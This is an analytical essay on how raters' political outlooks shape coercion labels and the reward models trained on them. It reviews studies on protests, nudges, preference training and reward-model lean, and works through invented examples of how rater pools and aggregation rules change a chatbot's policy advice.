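Disapproving of the person under pressure made participants less willing to say that he was forced, which complicates the simple theory that people say "coercive" when they disapprove. Disapproving of the person applying the pressure may have the opposite effect, but the evidence is weaker. In the storm story, participants were more inclined to say the captain forced the sailor when the order was to drown passengers, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

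A vaccine mandate differs from all these stories because few people think parents do something terrible when they give in and vaccinate their children. Opponents mostly blame the government. If the pattern carries over, opponents will agree more readily than supporters that "the town coerces parents", while the two groups may differ less over whether "parents have no choice". Supporters may even be more inclined to accept the second statement if they think leaving a child unvaccinated is too irresponsible to count as a real option.

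These experiments show that moral judgment can change how people use "forced", but none of them compared people with different politics. Nearly everyone thinks it wrong to drown passengers or poison a patient, so the experiments don't show whether political opponents would describe the same event differently.

### One protest, two causes

In *They Saw a Protest*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2012) tested that with a video. About 200 American adults played jurors in a case where protesters were suing the police for breaking up their demonstration. The police said the protesters had threatened onlookers and blocked the way into a building, while the protesters said they had only argued passionately. The researchers told half the participants that the protest was against abortion and took place outside an abortion clinic. They told the other half that it was against the military's ban on openly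 gay members, known as "don't ask, don't tell", and took place outside a campus recruitment centre.

Everyone saw the same footage. Kahan's group, the Cultural Cognition Project, couldn't find stock film that would pass for both protests, because the two tend to attract very different-looking people. The researchers instead edited together scenes from 90 minutes of footage shot in 2009, when the anti-gay Westboro Baptist Church came to Cambridge, Massachusetts, and drew a crowd of counter-demonstrators. They then tested the video on a group of judges and lawyers to check that viewers would believe either story.

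The researchers sorted participants by cultural outlook rather than by party. Hierarchical people are comfortable with differences of rank and with traditional roles, while egalitarians want to reduce them. Individualists think people should look after themselves, while communitarians think society should look after its members. The table shows the share of each group who said the protesters were blocking pedestrians.

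| Outlook | Told it was an abortion clinic | Told it was a recruitment centre |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical communitarian | 39% | 74% |
| Hierarchical individualist | 62% | 83% |
| Egalitarian individualist | 76% | 45% |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 56% | 35% |

Both hierarchical groups reported more blocking when they thought the protest supported gay people serving in the military, and both egalitarian groups reported more when they thought it was against abortion. If the participants divided evenly, each figure comes from only about 25 people and could easily be off by ten points. But all four groups' answers differed in the expected direction, two by more than 30 points.

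These results are more troubling for coercion labels than the ship captain case. A non-moralised definition is supposed to keep politics out by having raters look only for facts such as force and threats. But Kahan and colleagues asked about facts of this kind, and people's answers depended on whose side the protesters were on. The researchers argue that constitutional theorists have worked too much on the content of free speech standards and too little on the psychology of applying them. A developer could make the same mistake by spending far more time on the definition of coercion than on recruiting raters.

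It's unclear whether participants saw different things. "Blocking" is a vague word, and two people can agree that a pedestrian had to squeeze past a crowd but disagree about whether the crowd blocked her. Some participants may also have known what they saw and given the answer that helped their side. The label looks the same in each case, so the distinction matters mainly to someone trying to fix the problem. A clearer definition of blocking would help people who disagree about the word, but not those who answer to help their side.

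Written advice also leaves less room for interpretation than a jostling crowd. If a chatbot recommends a $200 fine, raters of every outlook can see the fine. They are more likely to disagree when an answer says that officials should "press" companies to comply or that nurses should visit families "until they agree".

Newer experiments suggest that people on the left and right don't always apply double standards equally. In *Double Standards in Judging Collective Action*, Reimer, Branković and colleagues (2025) asked a total of 2,776 participants whether controversial protest actions, such as blocking a road, were acceptable. They preregistered all three experiments, publishing their plans in advance. Progressives found the same actions more acceptable when they shared the protesters' cause, whether the issue was workers' rights, defunding the police or abortion. Conservatives did so only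 for abortion, and only somewhat. They considered the actions equally unacceptable whether protesters were for or against defunding the police.

The conservatives' answers about the police protests look principled, at least on this issue, because they disapproved of disruption even by their own side. But Reimer and colleagues measured approval of the actions, and someone can admit that protesters are blocking a road and still approve of it, so this isn't a replication of the video experiment.

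Lawyers may apply a rule more consistently than the public does. *Ideology or Situation Sense*, a follow-up to the protest study, includes a case about a police officer who tips off a counselling centre that an activist may be trying to infiltrate it. When the centre was pro-life, 86% of egalitarian individualist students and 63% of hierarchical communitarian students thought the officer had broken the law. When it was pro-choice, the figures were 65% and 78%. Lawyers overwhelmingly read the statute the same way in both versions. Interpreting a law is their job, so this doesn't show that they would have agreed about what happened in the protest video. It does give some reason to think that practice with a rule helps people apply it consistently, and most raters have had no practice with a rule about coercion.

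### The same nudge for the other side's aim

The experiments closest to coercion labelling concern nudges, which are policies that steer people without forbidding anything or changing prices much. A typical nudge enrols workers in a pension automatically and lets them opt out. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, showed 462 American adults five nudges, including automatic enrolment and telling people what others in their situation do. They randomly paired each nudge with an example. Some examples had aims that liberals tend to like, such as getting poor people to claim food stamps, and others had aims that conservatives tend to like, such as getting rich people to claim a tax break on capital gains.

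The researchers then told participants to set the example aside and rate the nudge as a general approach to public policy. Participants said how much they supported and opposed it, and how ethical, unethical, coercive and manipulative they found it. The researchers averaged the six answers into an index of acceptability.

People's ratings of a nudge depended on the politics of the example they saw. Those who described themselves as very liberal rated a nudge 0.62 standard deviations more acceptable after a liberal example than after a conservative one, while very conservative people rated it 0.26 higher after the conservative example. (A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings varied overall.) The same person also tended to rate nudges higher when the examples suited their politics, so the result can't be due to differences between the people who saw each example.

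Three further experiments used only automatic enrolment. In study 2, the example was a real pensions law that both the Bush and Obama administrations had enforced, and each participant was told about only one administration. Studies 3 and 4 tested people who make policy for a living. The table gives the expected shift towards the version that suited a person's own side, in standard deviations. The last column gives the probability of a result at least this strong if politics made no difference to how people responded to the two versions.

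| Participants | The two versions | Very liberal | Very conservative | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 462 adults | Liberal or conservative aims | 0.62 | 0.26 | below 0.001 |
| 355 adults | Enforced under Obama or Bush | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 107 senior state and local officials | Food stamps or capital gains tax breaks | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.017 |
| 48 mayors | Teaching safe sex or intelligent design | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.079 |

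The first study provides most of the evidence. Tannenbaum and colleagues excluded 73 people from the second because they had already heard of the pension law, and including them raises P to 0.12, which is weak evidence. The sample of 48 mayors is too small to show much, and chance could easily have exaggerated their large figures. Still, the officials' results give no sign that political experience makes people's judgments less partisan. A developer who hired former legislators as expert raters might get labels at least as partisan as the public's.

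In the first row, the shift is more than twice as large for liberals as for conservatives, probably because participants generally preferred the liberal aims, not because liberals are that much more biased. The researchers fitted a straight line relating a person's politics to the shift, and a moderate at its midpoint favours the liberal examples by 0.18. This preference would make the shift larger at the liberal end and smaller at the conservative end. In the second study, where the aim stayed the same and only the president changed, the two shifts were nearly equal.

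A shift of 0.62 standard deviations is large enough to affect a coercion penalty. Suppose opinions follow a bell curve and half of a group of very liberal raters would call a method coercive when it served a liberal aim. If their coercion labels moved as far as the index did, about 73% would call the same method coercive when it served a conservative aim. Among very conservative raters, a shift of 0.26 in the other direction would raise the share from 50% to about 60%. In the example of the town official, the chatbot switches from recommending the mandate to recommending evening clinics at a coercion score of 0.5, so either shift would be enough to change its advice.

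### What is left when the cues are gone

Tannenbaum and colleagues also described the nudges without naming a partisan aim or a president, and the link with ideology disappeared. They measured the correlation between how conservative people were and how acceptable they found the nudges, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. It was 0.00 in the first study and −0.06 in the second, which is indistinguishable from zero. Liberals and conservatives disagreed about nudges tied to a partisan aim or a president, but not about nudging in general.

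Some of the disagreement was also principled. In the first study, the researchers asked people whether governments should make laws to stop adults from harming themselves or should leave them alone. The more libertarian people were on this measure, the less acceptable they found nudges with no partisan example attached (r = −0.22). This correlation is modest, accounting for only about 5% of the variation in ratings, but it is what one would expect if some people object to governments steering anyone, for any purpose. When partisan examples were added, the correlation with libertarianism shrank to −0.10, while the correlation with people's attitudes to the aim in the example was 0.30.

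Libertarians objected, but conservatives as a group did not. The likely reason is that the researchers averaged each person's views on economic and social issues to place them on a single scale from very liberal to very conservative. A libertarian who wants low taxes and legal drugs ends up near the middle of that scale. A developer who recruits equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could therefore still have too many or too few libertarians, without being able to tell from the party labels.

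However, people can answer differently when a policy's aim changes without being biased. Someone using a moralised definition can consistently call an abortion ban coercive and a measles vaccine mandate not coercive if they think that the state may use force only to prevent harm to others and that a foetus has no right to protection. An opponent of abortion could use the same definition and reach the opposite verdict on the ban. The two disagree on principle about who has rights, even though their disagreement follows party lines. The nudge and protest experiments avoid this problem by asking questions to which the aim should be irrelevant. Whether a crowd is blocking a door doesn't depend on what it is protesting about, and people who have agreed to judge automatic enrolment in general shouldn't be influenced by which example they read.

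That makes it difficult to carry the results over to mandates. Researchers can describe automatic enrolment without saying what people are being enrolled in, but a vaccine mandate without the vaccine is just "a mandate". Tannenbaum and colleagues concede that removing partisan cues from a real proposal is often impractical. For the same reason, nobody can find out how raters would judge an abortion ban by hiding the fact that it concerns abortion. (Some cues, such as the name of a politician, are easier to remove from a rating task.)

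Nudges also leave people free to choose, so it is hard to call them coercive. People may rely on partisan cues about opt-out pensions because they have no firm view of their own. They seem to have firmer views about mandates and bans. Tannenbaum and colleagues cite surveys in which people disliked these more than nudges, even when the mandates served more popular aims. They also suggest that nudges may be unusually open to partisan bias because they often work without people noticing. If so, the shifts for a school mandate would be smaller. But Treger found that support for paternalistic policies, including taxes and bans, depends on which party proposes them, so partisan cues still seem to influence people with firmer views.

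Another limitation is that "coercive" was only one of six items in the index, so participants may have changed their answers about support a great deal and their answers about coerciveness only a little. The six answers were closely related, with a reliability score (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.87 to 0.89, which implies an average correlation between pairs of items of roughly 0.5 to 0.6. This suggests that people who opposed a nudge also tended to call it unethical, manipulative and coercive. But one item could behave differently without this being visible in the average, and "coercive" is the most likely to, because its meaning is the least like simple approval.

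All the participants in the nudge studies were Americans, and those in the first two were online workers in their early thirties on average. Using online workers is less of a drawback here than in most research, since AI developers also recruit many raters online. But people might respond differently in countries where party loyalty is weaker or tied to different issues, and the studies didn't test this.

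The change in opinion over time may be the best clue to whether people judge vaccine mandates by principle or by party cues. Republican support for requiring the MMR vaccine in public schools fell by 27 points between 2019 and 2025, although excluding an unvaccinated child from school was no less coercive in 2019. A lasting principle about force can't explain that fall by itself. Some Republicans may have sincerely adopted a new principle after the Covid mandates made them more sensitive to compulsion, while others may have learned from politicians they trust that Republicans oppose mandates. A rater from either group could mark the same answer as coercive, and a single label wouldn't show the rater's reason.

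## How does a divided pool of raters shape a reward model?

The developer has to combine raters' yes-or-no coercion labels into one training target, using an aggregation rule. When raters divide by party, ideology or cultural outlook, the chatbot's advice depends on both this rule and who is in the pool.

### An invented pool of 100 raters

Suppose 70 of a developer's raters belong to faction A and 30 to faction B. They label two answers. One advises a school board to exclude children who haven't had the measles vaccine. The other advises a board to exclude children who refuse to salute the flag, as West Virginia did until the Supreme Court stopped it in 1943. These are mirrored cases, alike in method and severity but with aims that appeal to opposite factions. In A, which likes the vaccine rule, 20% of raters call that rule coercive and 80% call the flag rule coercive. In B, the percentages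 are reversed. Altogether, 38 raters (14 from A and 24 from B) call the vaccine rule coercive, and 62 (56 from A and 6 from B) call the flag rule coercive.

Majority vote gives each answer the label that most raters chose, so the coercion score, C, is 0 for the vaccine rule and 1 for the flag rule. Soft labels use the share of raters who called the answer coercive, which gives scores of 0.38 and 0.62. In this example, each answer has an ordinary score, H, of 1, and the penalty's weight, λ, is 0.5. Each answer is compared with a voluntary alternative that nobody calls coercive, such as evening clinics or an optional ceremony. The alternative has a reward of 0.8.

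| Pool and rule | C, vaccine rule | Reward, vaccine rule | C, flag rule | Reward, flag rule | Endorsements that beat 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70–30, majority vote | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.50 | vaccine rule |
| 70–30, soft labels | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.69 | vaccine rule |
| 50–50, soft labels | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | neither |

With the 70–30 pool, the vaccine rule survives and the flag rule doesn't, whichever way the developer combines the labels. But under soft labels the vaccine rule wins by only 0.01. How much a margin matters depends on the term that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point in the last stage of training. If β (beta) is the strength of that term and training reaches its optimum, then

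P(endorse) / P(alternative) = [P₀(endorse) / P₀(alternative)] × e^((R − 0.8)/β)

Here P₀ is the chance of each answer before this stage, P is the chance after it, and R is the reward of the endorsement. Suppose the chatbot starts equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1. Without a penalty, it would endorse each rule 88% of the time. Majority vote leaves the vaccine rule at 88% and cuts the flag rule to 5%. Soft labels bring them to 52% and 25%, so the gap between the two rules is much smaller but remains.

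Soft labels also make the advice sensitive to small changes in the pool. The vaccine rule remains the recommended option only if C is below 0.4, which requires more than two-thirds of the raters to come from A. If the developer replaces four A raters with B raters, C rises to 0.404 and the recommendation switches to the clinics. Under majority vote, that replacement wouldn't change the labels. They would flip only when the pool was almost evenly split, since 51 raters from A produce the same 0 and 1 as 70 do.

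Few projects ask 100 people about every answer. If three raters drawn at random from this pool label each answer, about a third of the panels will have nobody from B. The majority will call the vaccine rule coercive 32% of the time and the flag rule 68% of the time. A reward model trained on many similar cases will learn roughly those averages, so majority vote in small panels exaggerates the pool's tilt only a little.

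The example probably understates the influence of raters from A because it gives both rules the same H. These raters would probably also find the vaccine advice more useful, so their numbers would help it in both H and C.

A 70–30 pool is plausible. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot replies. They aimed for a balance across the political spectrum, but 587 participants placed themselves on the liberal side and 208 on the conservative side.

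### What a balanced pool does

A developer could respond by recruiting equal numbers of raters from each faction. Half the raters then call each rule coercive, and both rewards fall to 0.75, below the reward for the voluntary alternative. With β at 0.1, the chatbot endorses each rule 38% of the time. It no longer favours one faction's rule over the other's, but it now leans towards inaction, or at least towards voluntary measures.

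The penalty would depend more on how much raters disagree than on how much force a measure involves. Suppose only 5% of raters call it coercive to jail burglars. An answer that recommends jailing them would keep a reward of 0.975, although prison is a much heavier use of force than exclusion from school. The penalty would fall mostly on new proposals, not on laws that people have long accepted. Some people would still welcome it, because an adviser arguably should hesitate before recommending a measure that half the public thinks is coercive.

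Inaction can also favour a side. Suppose users ask about 100 proposed rules and, for each one, most of one faction calls it coercive and most of the other doesn't. Faction A wants 80 and faction B wants 20. A balanced pool penalises all of them equally, so A loses four times as often as B. The party less happy with existing law usually has more new rules to propose, so which real party would be in A's position depends on the time and place.

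When λ is below 0.4, both rules beat the alternative even if raters are evenly divided. So a developer who has balanced the pool still decides, by setting λ, how much the chatbot resists contested rules in general.

### Cases, wording, instructions and graders

Balancing the raters doesn't help much if the cases come mainly from one side. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 policy proposals from the news while the left is in government, and most of the coercive ones concern vaccines, guns and emissions. Even if raters of every outlook label them fairly, the reward model could still learn to associate coercion with public health and the environment. With few abortion bans in its training data, it might score one as if it were a milder policy that resembles it, such as clinic licensing.

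To get a variety of viewpoints, Ali and colleagues instructed a chatbot to answer some questions as a Republican voter, but they had no matching instruction for a Democratic voter. This imbalance is a minor flaw in a study of how different people rate the same replies, but it would be a serious one in a dataset meant to teach a model what coercion looks like.

Wording alone can bias the labels toward one political side. In 2021, American support for employers' vaccine rules fell sharply when pollsters mentioned that people would lose their jobs. If the person or model that writes the cases describes one side's policies by their aims ("protect pupils") and the other side's by their penalties ("expel pupils"), even a rater with no political leaning might label them differently.

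The instructions can also build in a baseline for judging coercion. If raters are told to score whether an answer would add a penalty to current law, advice to keep an abortion ban in Texas scores 0, and advice to adopt the same ban in Colorado scores 1. Both score 1 if raters are told to score whether an answer restricts what people could do if there were no law on the subject. The first version favours whoever won the last political fight in each state, and a developer could choose it just because it seems easy to apply.

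If an AI model grades the answers instead of people, there is no pool to balance, and C depends on the grader's biases. A grader that favored A as much as the 70–30 pool does would repeat that bias in every label.

### Training on liberal or conservative ratings

The invented example assumes that a group's labels carry through to the finished chatbot. Ali and colleagues tested this assumption with real ratings. Each participant read five replies from a chatbot without safety filters to questions about gender, and rated them for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The study collected 27,375 ratings on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

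Conservatives had 27% greater odds than liberals of giving the replies a higher rating for emotional awareness, and 28% greater odds for sensitivity. If half of liberals agreed that a reply showed emotional awareness, for example, about 56% of conservatives would. Politics made no detectable difference to the other three ratings.

The researchers then trained seven small open models on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness and, separately, on an equal number of conservatives' ratings. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of replies and makes the higher-rated one more likely and the other less likely, without a separate reward model. Models trained on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware replies about 5 percentage points more often (p = 0.01).

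Liberals gave lower ratings than conservatives, but their ratings produced the higher-scoring models. This is possible because DPO learns from comparisons, so adding one point to every reply would leave the order unchanged. Either the two groups ranked the replies differently, or the conservatives' more generous ratings bunched together and gave the models less to learn from. Similarly, a faction's coercion labels affect the advice only if they score some answers higher than others.

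An AI model, GPT-4o-mini, classified replies as emotionally aware or not. Two human experts checked 50 replies and agreed with its labels 85% of the time on average. If those labels were closer to liberals' idea of emotional awareness, chatbots trained on liberals' ratings would score higher by that standard. The finding that the two sets of ratings produced different chatbots would still hold, but it would be harder to say that one set was better.

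The null result for toxicity is somewhat encouraging because it suggests that people with different politics can apply a loaded word in much the same way, at least when they have a definition. The definition here mentioned rudeness, disrespect, threats and attacks on groups. But the estimate is imprecise. Conservatives' odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 0.94 times those of liberals, with p = 0.50, which implies a 95% interval from about 0.79 to 1.12. That range includes a gap as large as the 18% difference the researchers found between men and women. Because the political groups' toxicity ratings hardly differed, the main experiment compared training on liberals' and conservatives' ratings only for emotional awareness.

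None of the five ratings concerned coercion, and the replies were about gender, so participants were not asked to judge fines, mandates or taxes. Coercion labels could differ little by party, as the toxicity ratings did, or more, as the emotional awareness ratings did. They could also divide people far more than either of those ratings.

### Disagreement within each group

Liberals also disagreed a great deal with one another, as did conservatives. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. A developer who recruits one conservative for each panel therefore can't assume that person's label represents what conservatives think.

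Raters within each of the two invented factions would agree about equally well. If raters in A labelled equal numbers of vaccine rules and flag rules, their alpha would be 0.36. Alpha for the whole 70–30 pool would be only 0.06, because the factions tend to give opposite labels. Toxicity labels don't seem to have split raters this way. Alpha was 0.38 among men and 0.38 among women, and both groups include liberals and conservatives, so sorting people by politics barely raised agreement. If coercion labels divided people as sharply as in the invented example, sorting by politics would raise agreement a lot.

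Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement, using toxicity ratings from the whole pool. The table shows how much each method reduced the toxicity of the models' replies, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| How the researchers handled disagreement | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings of each reply | 0.229 |
| Took the majority's rating | 0.158 |
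| Took one rater's rating at random | 0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous replies | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked about 53% better than majority vote. Some of that could be due to quantity, since each reply had about three raters and this method used all their ratings, while requiring unanimity left only about one reply in seven. But averaging also worked 45% better than majority vote, even though both produce one rating per reply. The models apparently learned something from how far people disagreed.

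The format of the ratings mattered less. The five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, the three-point scale by 0.225 and the yes-or-no scale by 0.198. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging the original five-point ratings, and dropped neutral ratings from the yes-or-no version, so they didn't test how people would have answered a yes-or-no question.

Hardly anyone wants a more toxic chatbot, so these results show how well a model learns a goal that both sides share. They don't measure fairness between factions. In the invented example, soft labels reduce the tilt compared with majority vote, but a method that learns more from the labels could also learn more of any tilt in them. Testing this would require training models on a lopsided pool under each rule, then evaluating them on mirrored cases.

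This study also differs from a coercion penalty in its training method, because the penalty would normally work through reinforcement learning. Ali and colleagues tried one such method, GRPO, with rewards taken from the whole pool's ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness. It reduced toxicity by only 0.020, compared with 0.159 for DPO on the same data. They didn't use GRPO to compare liberals with conservatives. Its smaller effect means that reinforcement learning might pass on less of a group's outlook than DPO does, but it would be unwise to rely on that, because AI companies use reinforcement learning on a much larger scale than this study did.

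### The leanings of existing reward models

A reward model usually starts as a language model whose training data included a great deal of political text, so it may lean one way before it is trained on any coercion labels. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested for such a lean in three open reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. They used an AI model to write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three reward models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

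Human raters' politics could explain that result, so the researchers trained new reward models only to tell true statements from false ones, using science questions, facts from Wikipedia, trick questions and simple facts about the world. They removed the few political examples they found. Of the 12 models, one for each combination of three sizes and four datasets, 11 still scored left-leaning statements higher, and the lean usually grew with model size.

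The cause is unclear. Fulay and colleagues checked whether false statements and right-leaning ones shared a style, such as more frequent use of "not". A shared style may explain the lean for one of the four datasets, the simple facts written by AI models, but not for the other three. The AI model that wrote the political statements may also have written better arguments for the left, since a reward model may respond to the quality of an argument as well as its politics.

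The lean varied by topic. Both kinds of reward model favoured the left on climate, energy and labour unions, but favoured the right on taxes. If coercion scores varied in the same way, a reward model might score an answer about a carbon tax quite differently depending on whether the answer presented it mainly as a climate policy or mainly as a tax. An average political lean across topics would hide these differences.

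A later study, Elle's *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), found a different pattern. Elle gave seven open reward models 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, had each model score every possible answer, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models matched Southerners and people with less formal education best, and groups with more extreme political views relatively badly.

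How closely a model matched people overall depended mainly on the model. But the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was similar across models. For political parties, the average rank correlation was 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. Replacing one reward model with another won't remove any lean they share.

Part of this pattern may come from the method, however. A reward model that scored every answer equally would give each one the same percentage. It would then look most similar to the groups that disagree most among themselves, and least similar to strong partisans, who tend to answer alike. Models whose scores differ only slightly between answers would produce nearly the same ranking of groups.

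Both studies included UltraRM, so a difference between models can't fully explain the different patterns. The tests also measured different things. A reward model can favour the left-leaning statement in most pairs and still match committed liberals poorly across hundreds of survey questions. Elle's tests date from 2024, and Fulay and colleagues' models are at least as old, so neither study is a good guide to which way a current reward model leans. The studies do show that a reward model can have a political lean that nobody asked for, and that the lean a researcher finds depends on the test.

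Elle also tried to steer the models by describing a member of a particular group before each question, or by telling the model to answer as one. This made little difference, and most models matched a group better without it. A developer who tells an AI grader to judge coercion "as a conservative would" may not get labels that resemble those of conservatives.

### Datasets that label liberty

A few datasets come closer to labelling coercion because they label text for liberty. They draw on moral foundations theory, in which psychologists divide moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. The liberty foundation covers people's resentment of those who dominate them or restrict their choices.

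*The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022) contains about 38,000 exchanges between people and chatbots. Three workers read each exchange. Each wrote a moral rule that applied to the chatbot's reply, such as "It is wrong to abuse your kids", and marked which moral foundations the rule involved. The researchers planned to use the data to train penalty models that would make immoral replies less likely, which is similar to the proposal for coercion.

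Of the 186 workers, 25% leaned conservative, and they wrote 22% of the annotations. That is a smaller share than faction B has in the invented pool, although the rest were not all liberals. The researchers deserve credit for asking about politics, since other popular datasets of moral judgments lack this information. Without it, a developer couldn't measure the pool's imbalance or correct for it.

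The instructions to workers defined oppression as "wanting to restrict or suppress people's rights and personal choices". This combines a moralised definition, based on rights, with a non-moralised one, based on personal choices. A worker following the instructions could therefore mark a wage tax as either oppressive or not oppressive.

Before they could start, workers also had to match the researchers' answers on at least six of seven test questions. One question asked which foundation best fits the rule that it is inappropriate to share medical information without permission. The expected answer was authority. Someone who thinks the lack of permission is what matters might well have chosen liberty, and could then have missed no other question. A test like this makes labels more consistent partly by selecting people who already share the designers' view.

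Even so, workers found liberty hard to recognise. Their F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 100 is perfect, was 32.1 for identifying which rules involved liberty, compared with 57.3 for care. The best model scored 58.0 for liberty. A model can outscore people because training averages out the noise in thousands of labels and because the model learns the habits of this particular pool. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a new group of people would agree with the model.

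Other researchers have built lexicons, which are lists of words scored by how strongly each suggests liberty or oppression. *A Novel Lexicon for the Moral Foundation of Liberty* (Araque, Consoli and colleagues, 2024) combines several sources, including tweets that workers had labelled for liberty and oppression. It also uses 28,539 pairs of articles from Wikipedia and Conservapedia, an encyclopedia written from a conservative viewpoint, with Wikipedia standing for liberty and Conservapedia for its opposite. It uses a libertarian and a conservative Reddit forum in the same way.

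One of Araque and colleagues' methods scores a word based on the documents in which it appears most often. A word that is common in Conservapedia and rare in Wikipedia therefore moves towards oppression, even if it has nothing to do with force. They call the assumption that Wikipedia is strongly libertarian an obvious limitation of an earlier lexicon, yet they kept the articles as one of their sources.

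The results suggest that the lexicon reflects differences between the sources more than it reflects liberty. A classifier using the final word list distinguished Wikipedia from Conservapedia with an F1 of 89. On detecting whether Facebook posts about vaccination expressed liberty or oppression, it scored 52 or 43, depending on which tweets the researchers had trained it on. Random guessing would score about 50.

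An earlier lexicon, *LibertyMFD* (Araque, Gatti and Kalimeri, 2022), instead used the libertarian magazine *Reason* to represent liberty and general news stories to represent everything else. That choice is more natural, but the magazine articles averaged 1,235 words and some dated from 1968, while the news items averaged 71 words and began in 2013. A classifier could separate the two by style or period without learning anything about liberty. Both papers include the same vaccine posts, but the share expressing liberty or oppression is 11% in the 2022 paper and 89% in the 2024 paper, so one of them must have the labels reversed.

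Neither lexicon records whether anyone thought a particular policy was coercive. If a developer still used the later one to help estimate C, an answer could lose points for using words that are more common in Conservapedia, and two answers that recommended the same fine could get different scores.

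## How should raters be asked about coercion?

A rater who answers "Is this coercive?" has to choose a definition, work out whom the measure affects, guess what happens to people who refuse, and decide how bad that is. If two raters disagree, the developer can't tell which step caused the disagreement. Asking about each step separately would help identify it, but would probably also change how many measures are rated coercive.

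### Splitting the question

Five factual questions cover most of the elements in the main definitions of coercion: who would have to act differently under the measure, whether they agreed, what happens if they refuse, how severe that is, and whether they can avoid the measure. A sixth question, whether the measure is justified, gives raters a place to record approval or disapproval, so they have less reason to express it through the other answers.

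Suppose the town official's chatbot recommends a school vaccine mandate in one answer and a ban on apartment buildings in another. The table shows the item rewritten for each answer, with invented details and the responses a careful rater might give.

| Question | Vaccine mandate | Zoning rule |
|---|---|---|
| What does the chatbot recommend? | Bar children without the measles vaccine from the town's schools, with medical exemptions, and fine their parents $200 | Ban apartment buildings in residential districts, and fine owners who build one $500 a day |
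| Who has to act differently? | Parents of unvaccinated children | Landowners who want to build apartments |
| Did each of them agree? | No | No for existing owners, unclear for people who buy land later |
| What happens if they refuse? | The child loses a school place and the parents pay the fine | The owner pays until the building comes down |
| How severe is that? | A little over a day's pay for a household on $40,000, plus the cost of other schooling | About $15,000 a month |
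| Can they avoid it? | Home lessons replace the school place, but only moving away avoids the fine | They can build houses or sell the land |
| Is it justified? | The rater's own view | The rater's own view |

The details in the first row matter because "vaccine mandate" can mean different things. *Childhood Vaccination Mandates* classifies mandates by the vaccines they require, the type and severity of their penalties, and how officials enforce them or grant exemptions. According to *Health policy under the microscope*, penalties range from fines to suspension from work and even prison. People who favour penalties still disagree about which ones to use. In *Level of Acceptance of Mandatory Vaccination and Legal Sanctions*, of 394 people who supported legal or financial sanctions for refusing childhood vaccines, 59% accepted keeping the child out of nursery or kindergarten, 28% accepted fines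 and 21% accepted vaccination by force. The survey measured acceptance, not whether people considered these penalties coercive. But a rater who reads only "mandate" has to imagine a penalty before judging whether the mandate is coercive, and two raters may imagine different ones.

The other rows still require a lot of judgment. The zoning column lists landowners but omits people such as a nurse who would have rented one of the apartments and now has to live somewhere else. The vaccine column omits the children. If the AI developer supplies the list of affected people, it decides whose consent counts, but raters who write their own lists may name the people their own side worries about. Asking "Did each of them agree?" barely distinguishes one law from another, since the answer is nearly always no. Calling a lost school place a consequence of refusal already assumes a baseline.

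The question about avoiding the measure needs careful wording too. *How Mandatory Can We Make Vaccination?* points out that a mandate gives people no permitted way to refuse, although they can still disobey and take the penalty. One rater could therefore write that parents can refuse and another that they can't, even if they agree on the facts. "Can they avoid both the vaccine and the penalty?" would be clearer.

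Some of these questions don't need raters. The developer can calculate how many days' pay a $200 fine takes from a household earning $40,000 a year. Asking raters to score severity from 1 to 5 would add a new kind of disagreement. As Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) note in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, some raters may use only the ends of a scale or bunch their scores around a few points, so two people who consider a fine equally severe could give it a 3 and a 5.

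### Factual questions produce more violations

The best evidence on splitting a judgment into factual questions comes from a study of nonpolitical rules, *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023). The researchers invented four codes: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal. Without seeing the code, one group of online workers said whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted a violation if a worker marked any of the three. Another group read the code, said directly whether the item broke it, and then said which features justified their answer. For each code, 20 people in each group judged each of 2,000 images or comments.

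The factual questions produced more violations under all four codes, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Counting a violation for any one of three features could explain some of this, since mistakes add up. If people wrongly marked each feature 10% of the time, 27% of items would have at least one feature wrongly marked. But workers who didn't know the code also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a "yes" means accusing somebody. They didn't test this directly, but telling the first group about the setting, for instance that the dogs would live in small indoor spaces, didn't close the gap.

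The difference carried over to the models the researchers trained. Those trained on factual answers found too many violations, and their accuracy fell by about as much as it did when 20% to 40% random noise was added to the labels. If coercion labels showed a similar gap, a school mandate that 40% of raters would call coercive when asked directly might score 0.55 or 0.6 when raters were asked factual questions. In the town example, with λ at 2, that would switch the chatbot's advice from the mandate to evening clinics. Lowering λ would correct this only on average, because the gap varies a lot between items. The two methods gave significantly different results for 38% of the meals but only about 4% of the comments.

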